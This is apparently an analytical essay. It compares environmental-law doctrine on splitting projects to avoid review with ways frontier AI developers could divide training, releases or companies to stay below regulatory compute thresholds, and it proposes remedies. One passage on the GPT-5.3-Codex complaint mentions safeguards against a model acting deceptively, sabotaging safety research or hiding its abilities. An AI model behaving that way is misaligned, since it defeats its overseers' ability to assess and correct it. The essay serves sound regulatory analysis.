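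Tennessee Gas said it did not know it was starting a series when it began the first project. The court replied, "That may be so", but considered only what FERC could see while reviewing the third project. By then, the connection between the projects was obvious.

### A pipeline that FERC could review in parts

Four years later, in *City of Boston Delegation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2018), the D.C. Circuit ruled in favor of another company that was upgrading a pipeline in three projects. The company was Algonquin Gas Transmission, whose system runs from New Jersey to Massachusetts. The project before the court cost $972 million and included 29.2 miles of replacement pipe and 8.2 miles of new pipe. Algonquin was also planning two others, Atlantic Bridge and Access Northeast. A Massachusetts town and several environmental groups argued that FERC should have covered all three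 in one impact statement.

FERC approved the first project in March 2015. Algonquin applied for Atlantic Bridge that October and never filed a full application for Access Northeast, so FERC never had two of the projects awaiting approval at the same time. The projects also had different prices and opening dates and largely different customers, and the court accepted that none of them needed the others to reach the gas market.

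Later events supported FERC. Algonquin cut Atlantic Bridge's planned capacity by nearly 40% and the length of replacement pipe by 88%, and in June 2017 it withdrew Access Northeast from FERC's preliminary review. A joint statement in 2015 would have greatly overstated the effects of Atlantic Bridge. One drawback of combining projects early is that the agency studies, and the public argues about, things that may never happen.

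However, the outcome depended partly on dates that the company controlled. Nothing suggests that Algonquin delayed its second application on purpose, but a company that did so would benefit in the same way. FERC's statement did discuss the combined effects of the first project and Atlantic Bridge, and the court noted that later reviews could cover the total effects once they were better known. Such reviews would inform the public but leave it fewer choices, because the first project would already have its permit by then. In a later pipeline case, the D.C. Circuit still considered how much projects depend on each other and whether they overlap in time.

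### Foreseeable later phases in California

California law makes it harder for a developer to avoid review by waiting. In the California Supreme Court case *Laurel Heights Improvement Assn. v. Regents of University of California* (1988), the university had bought a 354,000-square-foot building in a San Francisco neighbourhood and planned to move pharmacy research laboratories into it. The laboratories used toxic chemicals, possible carcinogens and radioactive materials. A state agency held a lease on about half the building until 1990, with an option to stay until 1995, so the university could use only about 100,000 square feet at first. The university's environmental report covered only that part.

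The university argued that it did not have to study the remaining space because it had not formally approved any use for it. The court disagreed because an assessment is supposed to come before approval. If an agency could wait to assess a project until after approving it, it would end up writing reports to justify what it had already decided.

The court then ruled that a report must cover future expansion or other later action if two conditions are met: the action is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the first project, and it is significant enough that it will probably change that project's scope, nature or environmental effects. If either condition is not met, the agency can leave the later action for another report, which it must finish before approving that action.

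The university's own documents showed that the expansion was foreseeable. In them, the university said that the school would occupy the whole building when the tenants left, and estimated that the number of people there would rise from 460 to 860. The court contrasted this with an earlier case about two exploratory oil wells in Los Angeles, in which nobody could know before drilling whether commercial production would follow.

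*Laurel Heights* goes further than the federal pipeline cases. The university had to consider the second set of laboratories in its review even though the first could operate without it, and so had some independent utility, and years would pass between them. The ruling also differs from *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to require a study of a regional programme that no agency had proposed. In California, a foreseeable later phase can require study before anyone proposes it. The court said that studying a project too early could waste public money, but it also warned that the later a review begins, the more "bureaucratic and financial momentum" a project has. As in the pipeline case, the remedy was mild. The university had to write a new report, but the court let its current work in the building continue.

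### What *Seven County* left of the American rule

In May 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the federal rule in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted a railway of about 88 miles to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The federal Surface Transportation Board studied the railway but did not examine in detail the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. The D.C. Circuit found this inadequate because moving more oil was the railway's whole purpose, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0.

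Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that an agency must study the effects of the project in front of it but not those of projects "separate in time or place". A project's own effects can occur far away. If polluted water flows from the railway and kills fish many miles downstream, that is still an effect of the railway. But the agency need not study the effects of a new oil well, because the well is a separate project. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that an agency need not study a later project's effects merely because that project is foreseeable, or even because it depends on the first one's approval.

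Justice Sotomayor and two others agreed with the result for a narrower reason. The railway would have to carry any lawful freight its customers offered, so the Board had no power to reject the railway because of what people did with the oil. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), these justices would have decided the case on that ground alone. Under their approach, an agency with authority over both parts of a divided project could not use this case to justify leaving one part out of its review, though the majority's limits on time and place could help even that agency do so.

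Some of the segmentation rule clearly survives. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, reads the decision as still requiring an agency to consider other projects that are under its authority and so interrelated that they are effectively one project. The Tennessee Gas upgrades fit this description, since FERC licensed all four and they formed one pipe. The logging road probably fits too, because the Forest Service controlled both the road and the sales. The rule also has a basis outside the rescinded regulations, because the Supreme Court said in *Kleppe* that an agency must consider together any proposals pending before it at the same time that would have a combined effect on a region.

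But Kranz and Perls warn that the ruling may blur the difference between a separate project and an unlawful segment. Judges still decide for themselves whether an agency has authority over a second project, which is a legal question, but they must now largely defer to the agency on where one project ends and another begins, which is a factual question. An agency that divides a project can therefore make it look like two separate ones. Kranz and Perls also question the Court's assurance that other agencies will review the separate projects in due course, because more projects, or parts of projects, are likely to be exempt if Congress or the agencies limit NEPA's reach.

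Federal appeals courts issued 32 substantive NEPA decisions in 2025, according to Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*. Four involved segmentation claims, and the agencies won on all four. The Eleventh Circuit decided one, about an Army Corps of Engineers permit, before *Seven County*. The D.C. Circuit decided the other three afterwards, all in cases against FERC.

In two of these cases, FERC lacked authority over the other part of the project. In one, that part was a facility that a state had to authorise. In the other, it was a gas turbine that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was planning and that the new pipeline would supply. The pipeline and the turbine look rather like the road and the timber sales in *Thomas*, since each agency approved the first to serve the second. But the Forest Service controlled both the road and the timber sales,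 while FERC controlled only the pipeline. The court also accepted FERC's assumption that the turbine would go ahead with or without this pipeline.

The third case, *Gas Transmission Northwest v. FERC*, may matter more for segmentation because the court did not rely on a lack of authority. FERC had declined to assess the replacement of some compressors together with a pipeline expansion. The court accepted that these were "separate, independent projects" and not two phases of one, so FERC's decision not to assess them together was reasonable. That is compatible with *Delaware Riverkeeper* if the replacements were useful by themselves. No appeals court in 2025 faced facts as bad for the agency as those in *Delaware Riverkeeper*, so we do not yet know whether one would still overturn such an artificial division.

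### Thresholds in Ireland, Spain and India

The American cases are mostly about whether the parts of a project are connected, because NEPA's main threshold is a judgement about significance. Size limits are more common elsewhere. They are easy to apply, but a developer can see exactly how small each part must be to avoid review.

EU law let member states decide when some types of project needed an environmental assessment, and Ireland set thresholds based on size. The threshold was 50 hectares for peat extraction and, for new forests, 70 hectares planted by one developer over three years. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion because its thresholds ignored a project's nature and location. Even a small project can do serious harm in a sensitive place, such as a rare bog.

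The court also held that developers must not evade the directive by splitting projects. Projects that are likely to have significant effects together must not all escape assessment because nobody considered their combined effects. Ireland did not deny that no peat project had ever been assessed, even though machines had turned small-scale peat cutting into an industry. In forestry, several developers could plant next to one another and each stay under 70 hectares. They might have acted independently, so this was not splitting in the usual sense, but the effect on the land was the same and the court treated it as the same failure.

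In *Commission v Spain* (C-227/01, 2004), the duty to assess depended on the type of project rather than a numerical threshold. EU law required an assessment for long-distance railway lines. Spain was rebuilding the roughly 250-kilometre line between Valencia and Tarragona and had not properly assessed a section of about 13 kilometres. It argued that the work on this section only improved an existing line. The court considered the whole line, reasoning that a government could otherwise avoid assessing any long railway by dividing it into short sections.

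British courts have applied the European rule to projects whose parts have separate planning permissions. In *Burridge v Breckland District Council* (2013), one permission was for a plant to make gas from biomass, and another was for a heat and power plant about a kilometre away that would burn the gas. An underground pipe was to connect them. The Court of Appeal held that they were a single project, according to the Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting*. Brodies' *Environmental impact assessment* says that under the British test, a development should not be considered alone if it is in reality "an integral part of an inevitably more substantial development". The word "inevitably" makes this test narrower than California's, which requires only a foreseeable consequence.

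Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one* explains that a study of two developments' cumulative effects is generally narrower than a study of them as a single project. Treating them as one project can also trigger an assessment that neither would have needed alone.

India's Supreme Court used a blunter remedy in *Deepak Kumar v. State of Haryana* (2012). Haryana was auctioning the right to dig sand, gravel and boulders, much of it from riverbeds. National rules required environmental clearance only for mining leases of 5 hectares or more, and one auction notice offered plots of no more than 4.5 hectares. The court was concerned about the combined effect of many small quarries on a river. It barred states from granting or renewing leases of less than 5 hectares for such minerals without environmental clearance.

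The order removed the incentive to stay under the limit, but genuine small miners now had to seek clearance too. It also did not settle whether an authority should assess neighbouring leases together. An authority that reviews twenty leases separately can still miss their combined effect. In 2016 the environment ministry changed the rules so that leases less than 500 metres apart could count as a cluster and share one assessment.

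### How common is splitting?

Nobody knows how often developers split projects. Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, reviewed research, legislation, court cases and practice, mainly in Spain, and concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. He also found that lawmakers had concentrated on developers who split a project to avoid assessment altogether, although developers also split projects in other ways and for other reasons. Such a review can show that the problem is varied and widespread, but it is a weak basis for a percentage because known cases are not a random sample of all projects.

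The American count has the opposite weakness. It is exact, at four appeals out of 32, or one in eight, but it measures only how often opponents accused an agency of segmentation in cases that reached an appeals court in one year. It leaves out disputes that ended earlier and splits that nobody noticed. The most successful splits are the least likely to appear in any count, because a project that stays below a threshold may produce no assessment for a researcher to find.

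Researchers could look for an unusual number of projects just below a size limit. If a country with a 50-hectare limit had 40 quarries between 45 and 50 hectares and only five between 50 and 55, the limit would almost certainly be influencing developers. But some developers might have built a smaller quarry rather than split a larger one, which is harmless and perhaps what lawmakers hoped for. To identify split projects, researchers would also need to know who owned the neighbouring plots and what happened there over the next few years.

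Enríquez de Salamanca proposes replacing size limits with case-by-case examination. An official who looks at each proposal can ask what the neighbouring plots are for, and the developer has no fixed number to stay under. But small developers would no longer know in advance that they are exempt, and the official may be busy, careless or friendly with the applicant. He also recommends explicit bans on splitting and stronger assessments of whole plans and programmes, which would make the combined effects harder to overlook.

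### The tests in order of strictness

None of these tests requires proof that anyone meant to avoid review. This is sensible, because a developer can nearly always give an innocent reason for building in stages, and the reason is often true. Evidence about plans is still useful. For example, a memo describing a second phase helps show that the phase was foreseeable.

The table lists the tests from strictest to most lenient, though the order is approximate because they apply to different kinds of splitting. The last column describes how a developer might still escape each test.

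| Test | When it applies | Remaining way out |
|---|---|---|
| *Deepak Kumar* | To every lease for these minerals, however small | Separate studies that miss the combined effect, unless a cluster rule applies |
| *Commission v Ireland* | When projects are likely to have significant effects together, even if their developers are unconnected | Keeping later projects out of the authority's sight |
| *Laurel Heights* | When a later phase is foreseeable and would change the project or its effects | Keeping plans vague enough that the later phase looks speculative |
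| *Thomas* and the highway rule | When one part would make no sense without another | Giving each part some use of its own |
| *Delaware Riverkeeper* and *City of Boston* | When parts depend on one another and overlap in time | Waiting for one approval before applying for the next |
| *Seven County* | When the same agency has authority over parts so closely related that they are effectively one project | Placing the parts under different agencies, or persuading one agency that they are separate |

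## How could AI developers split their work to avoid review, and which rules would prevent it?

A law that applies only above a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it, whether the threshold is set in hectares of quarry or in training compute. For frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether a developer can stay below it by splitting its work depends on how the law defines a model, a developer and a release, so this is mostly a drafting problem.

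Developers train in stages, build on old models and release early versions for good technical and commercial reasons, so dividing work is not evidence of a bad motive. The table therefore separates what developers do from any evidence that they did it to avoid review.

| Form of splitting | The practice itself | Use to avoid review |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing training compute among several steps | Documented, and routine | Possible only |
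| Training on another model's outputs | Documented | Possible only |
| Repeated small modifications | Documented | Possible only |
| Calling a release a preview or point version | Documented: in 2025 Google and OpenAI each cited a model's status to explain a missing safety document | Critics alleged that Google broke a promise, but nobody has shown intent |
| Keeping a model internal | Documented: the research model behind the July 2026 attack | Possible only |
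| Dividing work among affiliates, contractors or countries | Documented for affiliates, which have separate legal duties | Possible only |

### Three training steps and one threshold

Suppose a developer pretrains a model and then improves it with reinforcement learning. Some months later, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on narrower data.

| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? |
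|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7×10²⁵ | 7×10²⁵ | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 2×10²⁵ | 9×10²⁵ | No |
| Later fine-tuning | 2×10²⁵ | 1.1×10²⁶ | Yes, from halfway through this step |

A law that counted each step separately would never cover this model. California's lawmakers closed that gap by counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). New York copied the wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later training can push a model over the threshold even if pretraining did not.

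SB 53 handles the timing less well. If the developer sells the 9×10²⁵ version in March and finishes the fine-tuning in September, the Act requires no report on the March version, because it is not yet a frontier model. A written plan for the September step would make the company a frontier developer from the start, because the Act counts compute a developer "intends to use", but the March version would still not be a frontier model. California's environmental law is stricter here, since under *Laurel Heights* the first review would have to cover a foreseeable and significant second phase.

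The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times lower, so this model would pass it a seventh of the way through pretraining. Dividing every number in the table by ten gives a proper test of the European rule, because the total is then 1.1×10²⁵, just above the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a company does to its model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of one model's life, so the compute from each step is added together. The company should estimate the total before that run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, it should keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life.

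However, the estimate can be off by 30%. A company that honestly estimated 8.5×10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.1×10²⁵, an error larger than either of the two later steps. Companies must use their best judgement and document their assumptions, so the Commission has a record to check if a total falls suspiciously close to the threshold.

Neither law fully addresses models that branch from a shared base. Suppose the developer makes two versions of its 7×10²⁵ base model, using 2×10²⁵ to improve one at programming and another 2×10²⁵ to improve the other at biology. Each version totals 9×10²⁵, so SB 53 covers neither. That is reasonable if they are separate products, but less so if the developer averages their weights into a single model. The Commission would then count the training behind both sets of weights, which comes to 1.1×10²⁶ if the shared base counts once. SB 53 doesn't mention merging, and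 it is unclear whether training one branch counts as a modification applied to the other. If the developer instead keeps both versions and sends each question to the better one, neither law adds their training compute together.

### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less compute of its own.

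According to the law firm A&O Shearman, New York's original law covered models produced by distilling a frontier model, including those trained on its outputs to reach similar capabilities. It applied only if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million, which excluded very small models. The March 2026 amendment removed this clause, one of the changes that Cooley says brought New York closer to California, whose SB 53 has no such clause. A student trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP is therefore not a frontier model in either state, even if its teacher used 2×10²⁶.

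Under the Commission's approach, a company that trains a model on generated data that is not public must count the compute used to produce that data, including any examples it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher model or auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out the compute used to produce publicly accessible generated data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

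Suppose a European company trains a teacher model with 5×10²⁵ FLOP, then uses 2×10²⁴ to generate private data and 6×10²⁴ to train a student on it. The student's total is 8×10²⁴, just below the European threshold. If the company had used 5×10²⁴ on the data, perhaps by generating more and discarding most of it, the total would have been 1.1×10²⁵ and the presumption of systemic risk would apply. If it had published the data rather than keeping it private, the total would have been only 6×10²⁴.

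It makes sense to leave a teacher model's training out of a student's compute count, because one teacher can supply data for dozens of students, including small models that run on a phone. Counting the teacher's whole training for each student would put a phone's spelling checker in the same class as a frontier model. But the exclusion also makes compute a poor measure of how dangerous a student is.

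A student model that a company distills from its own teacher model might still be covered in another way. The guidelines define a model broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The Commission could argue that the student is a continuation of a teacher it already regulates. The company could reply that the same guidelines treat the teacher as a separate "parent" when counting compute.

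### Small modifications by one company

A developer can also change a model so gradually that no single update seems to need a new assessment. Adding up the compute doesn't solve this, because a model that has already passed 10²⁶ FLOP can change a lot with little further training. Under SB 53, the developer must report again when it deploys a "substantially modified version", and its own safety framework must describe how it decides which versions qualify.

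Whether an update counts as substantial can depend on which earlier version the company compares it with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each monthly update raises a model's success rate on a hacking test by 4 percentage points, and the company treats a rise of 10 points or more as substantial. No update qualifies if the company compares each version with the previous one, but the third qualifies if it compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, because the total rise is then 12 points.

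OpenAI's governance framework gets this partly right. Every six months, the company checks whether to update a report by asking whether capabilities have changed materially since that report's last update, so small changes can add up across checks. For models under EU law, it also promises an update if its reasons for accepting the risk have been "materially undermined", for example by further training or by new uses in its products. The framework gives no figure for a material change, which is understandable because it covers several kinds of risk, but this leaves the company to judge which of its own changes are material.

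### Small modifications by other companies

Responsibility is harder to assign when another company changes the model. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat that company as a new provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that this high threshold will exempt most fine-tuning, so that companies can build on existing models without heavy paperwork.

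If a second company does the final 2×10²⁵ of fine-tuning on the 9×10²⁵ model from the earlier example, its modification is 22% of the original, so it does not become a provider under this rule. If it fine-tunes the model twice more by the same amount, its three modifications total 67% of the original. It is unclear whether they should be counted together, because the guidelines refer to "the modification" in the singular and have no express rule for a series.

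The result also depends on which model counts as the original. If each new version replaces the last as the starting point, the three modifications are only 22%, 18% and 15%. If three companies in turn each added just under a third to the previous version, the total would be nearly 2.4 times the starting amount, and none of them would have exceeded the one-third threshold.

The one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could apply that test to a series of modifications as a whole. *Commission v Ireland* would support this by analogy, because the court there objected to a system that let many small projects escape assessment together. The guidelines are not legally binding, so a court might reach its own view.

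If the second company does not know how much compute the original model used and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3×10²⁴. The same 2×10²⁵ modification is six times that limit, so the second company becomes a provider. Oddly, its duties therefore depend on whether the first company disclosed how much compute it used.

SB 53 has a different gap. The finished model in this example was trained with 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP, so it is probably a frontier model. But the Act's duties apply only to a frontier developer, a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on the model to reach the threshold. The first company used 9×10²⁵ FLOP and the second used 2×10²⁵, so on a literal reading neither qualifies and nobody has to file a report. No court has considered the point, but one could avoid this result by counting the original run toward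 the second company's total, since the rule for counting a model's compute includes that run.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same phrase. Two companies that planned a model's training together could therefore count as one developer. The phrase would not cover a company that downloaded published weights and improved them without the original developer's involvement. SB 53's definitions do not include "person".

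### Previews and point versions

Two disputes in 2025 were about how a company labeled its release. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied yet, so the arguments concerned voluntary promises.

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model without a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests. Paying subscribers could use it immediately, and other users of Google's app could within days. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a first version of the card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch and two months before general availability.

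In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a transparency pledge it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had checked the model. Google openly treated the experimental label as a reason to publish later, but there is no evidence that it chose the label to delay publication. Developers also use experimental releases to find faults before promising customers a stable product.

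OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, its name for a similar document. The company said it did not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. When it added the model to ChatGPT in May, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 offered no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which had a system card by then.

This argument is sensible if the older assessment covers the new model's risks. The weakness is comparing a model only with the company's best. As the best models improve, a model that could help someone attack a power station may stop being "frontier" without becoming less dangerous.

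Labels would matter less under SB 53, because its definition of deployment does not depend on what a company calls the release. The definition has an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A preview for 200 invited programmers might fit that exception, but one open to everyone with a phone would be hard to describe that way. SB 53 does not limit the number of testers or the length of the test, so cases between those extremes are open to argument. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of that state's law, also excluded access given mainly for research, a purpose that is easier to claim. A legislature could end the exception after a fixed number of users or weeks.

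GPT-4.1's status under SB 53 would have depended on whether its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, not on how OpenAI used the word "frontier". OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train the model.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February without safeguards that the company's own framework required. This first public accusation under SB 53 did not involve a release label or a divided project, but it shows how the wording of a trigger can decide whether a duty applies.

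OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. According to the Midas Project, this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It interpreted the safeguards as necessary only if high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed the model lacked this ability.

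OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that the company could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global tests of autonomous work. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

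The argument about proof is the stronger of the two, since OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. In the governance framework it published three months later, OpenAI said it had sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. If it had done the same for autonomy, it would have had to apply the safeguards unless the indirect tests were good enough to rule out long-range autonomy.

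If a rule applies only when two conditions are met, a developer can avoid it by not meeting one of them. A drafter who needs both conditions should therefore specify what happens if nobody can measure one reliably. Presuming that the condition is met would put the burden of proving otherwise on the developer, which has the model and can run more tests.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can avoid a duty that applies only at release by never releasing the model. OpenAI had not released the research model behind the July attack on Hugging Face, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. OpenAI later called for a stronger law, and nothing suggests that it kept the model internal to avoid review.

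Better counting would not have helped, because the public report is due only at release. In the EU, the exclusion for internal models does not cover models that are essential to providing a product or service to others. A teacher model used only to train commercial student models might count as essential, but a model used for open-ended research probably would not.

### Affiliates, contractors and countries

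A large company could set up a small laboratory with no sales and let it train the model. SB 53 addresses this by counting the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, toward the laboratory's own. Without that rule, the laboratory would escape most of the Act's requirements, which depend on revenue as well as compute (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

However, the Act does not expressly add affiliates' compute together. If one subsidiary did the pretraining in the example and another did the rest, each could argue that it had used less than 10²⁶ operations. New York's "acting in concert" wording makes that argument harder. An investor that funds a laboratory without controlling it is not an affiliate, so the laboratory would count only its own revenue. Even if its model exceeded the compute threshold, the laboratory would have to provide only a basic report on matters such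 as intended uses, without a summary of its risk assessments.

Contractors are a smaller problem in Europe. A company that has someone else develop a model and then sells it under its own name is the model's provider. Work that a contractor does on the company's behalf also counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. SB 53 covers a person who "initiated the training", which probably includes a company that orders a training run from a contractor. But the person must also have "used" the compute, and it is unclear from the Act whether buying a training service counts as using it.

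The Commission also has a rule for splitting work by country. If a developer gives its model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a product for sale in Europe, the developer is the provider and is responsible. If the developer clearly excluded European use, the customer becomes the provider and is responsible instead.

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research by accredited colleges there, but a company does not gain the exemption just by working with one. SB 53 has no express geographical limit, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state, so it is unclear how far SB 53 applies to a company that trains a model elsewhere and never offers it in California.

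Dividing legal duties between companies can be ordinary practice. OpenAI's American company is responsible for complying with SB 53, and its Irish company is the provider under EU law. Both use the same governance framework, so this division does not by itself remove a model from review.

### Counting more compute and more companies

The simplest remedy is a law that could extend the cumulative count to all the training in a model's history, whichever company supplied it, and to the compute used to generate private training data. This would close the loophole in the fine-tuning example by counting both companies' training together.

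It would still miss improvements that need no training. A developer can make a model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools or removing its safeguards. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, included both changes in its definition of "post-training modification", along with combining the model with other software. A compute count would also miss any efficient model that became dangerous with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

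Cumulative counting would burden harmless updates unless the law also had a test for their importance. Once a model's total exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, it stays above that threshold. Using 10²¹ FLOP to correct the model's Portuguese spelling would add about a thousandth of one percent to the total, but the result would still be a frontier model. SB 53's "substantially modified" test is useful here, and it would be better to fix the test's point of comparison than to remove the test.

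Counting affiliates' compute together would stop a company from dividing one model's training among its subsidiaries, but it would miss independent companies that build on each other's published weights. A carelessly drafted rule could also burden unrelated work. Suppose ten subsidiaries each train a different model for medical records, using 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP apiece. Their combined 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP would exceed the threshold, though no single model comes near it. The law should therefore add up the compute behind each model rather than all the compute a corporate group uses.

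### Using capability as a second trigger

Distilled and efficient models are the best argument for a capability trigger, which EU law already has. A model can be classified as posing systemic risk because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative. The student model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP could therefore still be covered.

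But the Commission expects the meaning of "most advanced" to change over time. That keeps the law focused on new models, but it could exempt older or distilled models that are still dangerous. A fixed description of a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help, would not weaken as other models improved.

A capability trigger misses any capability the tests don't reveal. It can also apply to models that fall below the limit. If the limit is 50 correct answers on a 100-task test, a model with a true success rate of 48% will reach it by chance more than a third of the time. Retesting before any duty applies would reduce this error. Updates for defensive work are a harder case, because training a model to find software flaws for repair also makes it better at finding flaws to attack. Developers should assess these updates even when their purpose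 is defensive.

### Assessing a family of models together

A developer could instead write one assessment for a base model and everything it makes from that base, with a short addition for each new version. The two branches in the earlier example would then share an assessment, and a distilled model could be covered by its teacher's. The Commission's broad definition of a model already comes close to this for a single company's work.

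Grouping models carries the opposite risk from splitting them, because a company could keep a much stronger version under an old assessment by calling it the same model. The Commission tries to prevent this by expecting companies to assess models continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Without those later checks, assessing a family of models together would be worse than assessing each one separately.

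It would also miss a model from a new pretraining run, even if the developer used the same methods and most of the same data. Among harmless products, the burden would fall most heavily on small student models. For example, a company with a translation model that runs on a watch might have to write an addition to the family's assessment. This is tolerable if the addition is a page explaining why the model lacks the family's dangerous abilities, but not if it reopens the whole assessment.

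### An independent-utility test for models

An assessor could adapt the American highway test to models by asking whether the developer would have made one model without the others. A teacher model built only to train a commercial student model would fail the test, so the developer would have to assess the two together, much as the Forest Service had to study its logging road with the timber sales.

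The test would not catch the split in the main example, because the March version, trained with 9×10²⁵ FLOP, is useful and profitable whether or not the September fine-tuning happens. Nearly every general-purpose model has some use of its own, so a developer could almost always pass. The California rule on foreseeable later phases would work better, because it depends on what the developer plans to do next and how much that would change the risk.

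An independent utility test can also cover too much if applied literally. A spelling correction has no use without the model it corrects, so every such correction would become part of the full assessment. The test is therefore most helpful for a narrow group of cases, especially internal teacher models and models that work only as parts of a larger system.

### A combined rule

No single remedy covers every form of splitting, but a fairly short rule could combine their better parts. This is a proposal built from the provisions above, not the text of any existing law:

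1. A model's total includes all the training in its history and the compute used to generate private training data for it.
2. Companies that are under common control, or that plan the training together, count as one developer.
3. The developer compares each update with the last version it fully assessed, and considers new tools and weaker safeguards as well as test scores.
4. A model below the compute threshold is covered if repeated tests show that it has a specified dangerous capability.
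5. If an update changes none of these things materially, the developer keeps a short record and needs no new assessment.

The first part would cover the three-step model, and the fourth would cover a dangerous student model. The spelling correction would need only a record. The hardest case is a small company that fine-tunes another developer's very large model for legal translation, because the first part would treat the company's model as exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. The company should be able to rely on the original developer's assessment and examine only its own change. EU law already limits a modifier's documentation duties in this way.

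Cost is a serious objection to going further. Fortune (2026) quoted Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, as saying that large companies may already have the systems and money to adapt to the wider requirements OpenAI proposed for California in August, but smaller competitors may not. A rule against splitting that made every modifier repeat OpenAI's assessment would do more to protect OpenAI from competition than to protect the public.

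California has an early opportunity to make some of these changes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in carrying out SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must review the Act's definitions by 1 January 2027, and it could propose counting compute across companies or adding a capability trigger. It must consider whether outsiders can verify a definition and whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it. A capability trigger would do poorly on the second criterion. The review does not cover the test for a substantially modified version, so the legislature would probably have to fix the problem of gradual updates.

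## Has assessment before commitment worked in environmental law, and would it work for AI?

California can penalise a developer for releasing a model without the report that SB 53 requires, but by then customers are already using the model. American courts have faced the same problem with ports, oil leases and railways since the 1970s. When an agency approved a project without an adequate assessment, a judge could order the work to stop (an injunction), cancel the approval (vacatur), or send the assessment back to be corrected while the project went ahead (remand without vacatur). The permitting law of December 2026 leaves judges only the last option in NEPA cases, but the older rulings show what each remedy can achieve.

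### Why a late assessment may change nothing

Maine wanted to build a six-berth cargo terminal on uninhabited Sears Island and connect it to the mainland by a causeway. The Sierra Club argued that the impact statement exaggerated the demand for berths and neglected an obvious alternative, enlarging the existing port across the water. Three federal environmental agencies broadly agreed. The trial judge refused to halt the work, partly because Maine could remove the causeway if it later lost the case.

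In the First Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, rejected that reasoning. A court that finds a NEPA violation can normally order only a better document. By the time the agency reads it, suppliers, workers, local officials and new businesses may depend on the project, and undoing it will cost more every month. Asking the agency to reconsider may then be "an exercise in futility". In his view, the irreparable harm was the added risk to the environment from a decision made without the facts, and that risk could exist even if the causeway could be removed.

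Breyer compared NEPA with an Alaskan conservation law that protects land used for hunting and fishing. The Alaskan law limits what an agency may decide, so a court can make the agency move or shrink a project even if the study comes late. NEPA gives courts no such power. Timing therefore matters most when an assessment can only inform a decision.

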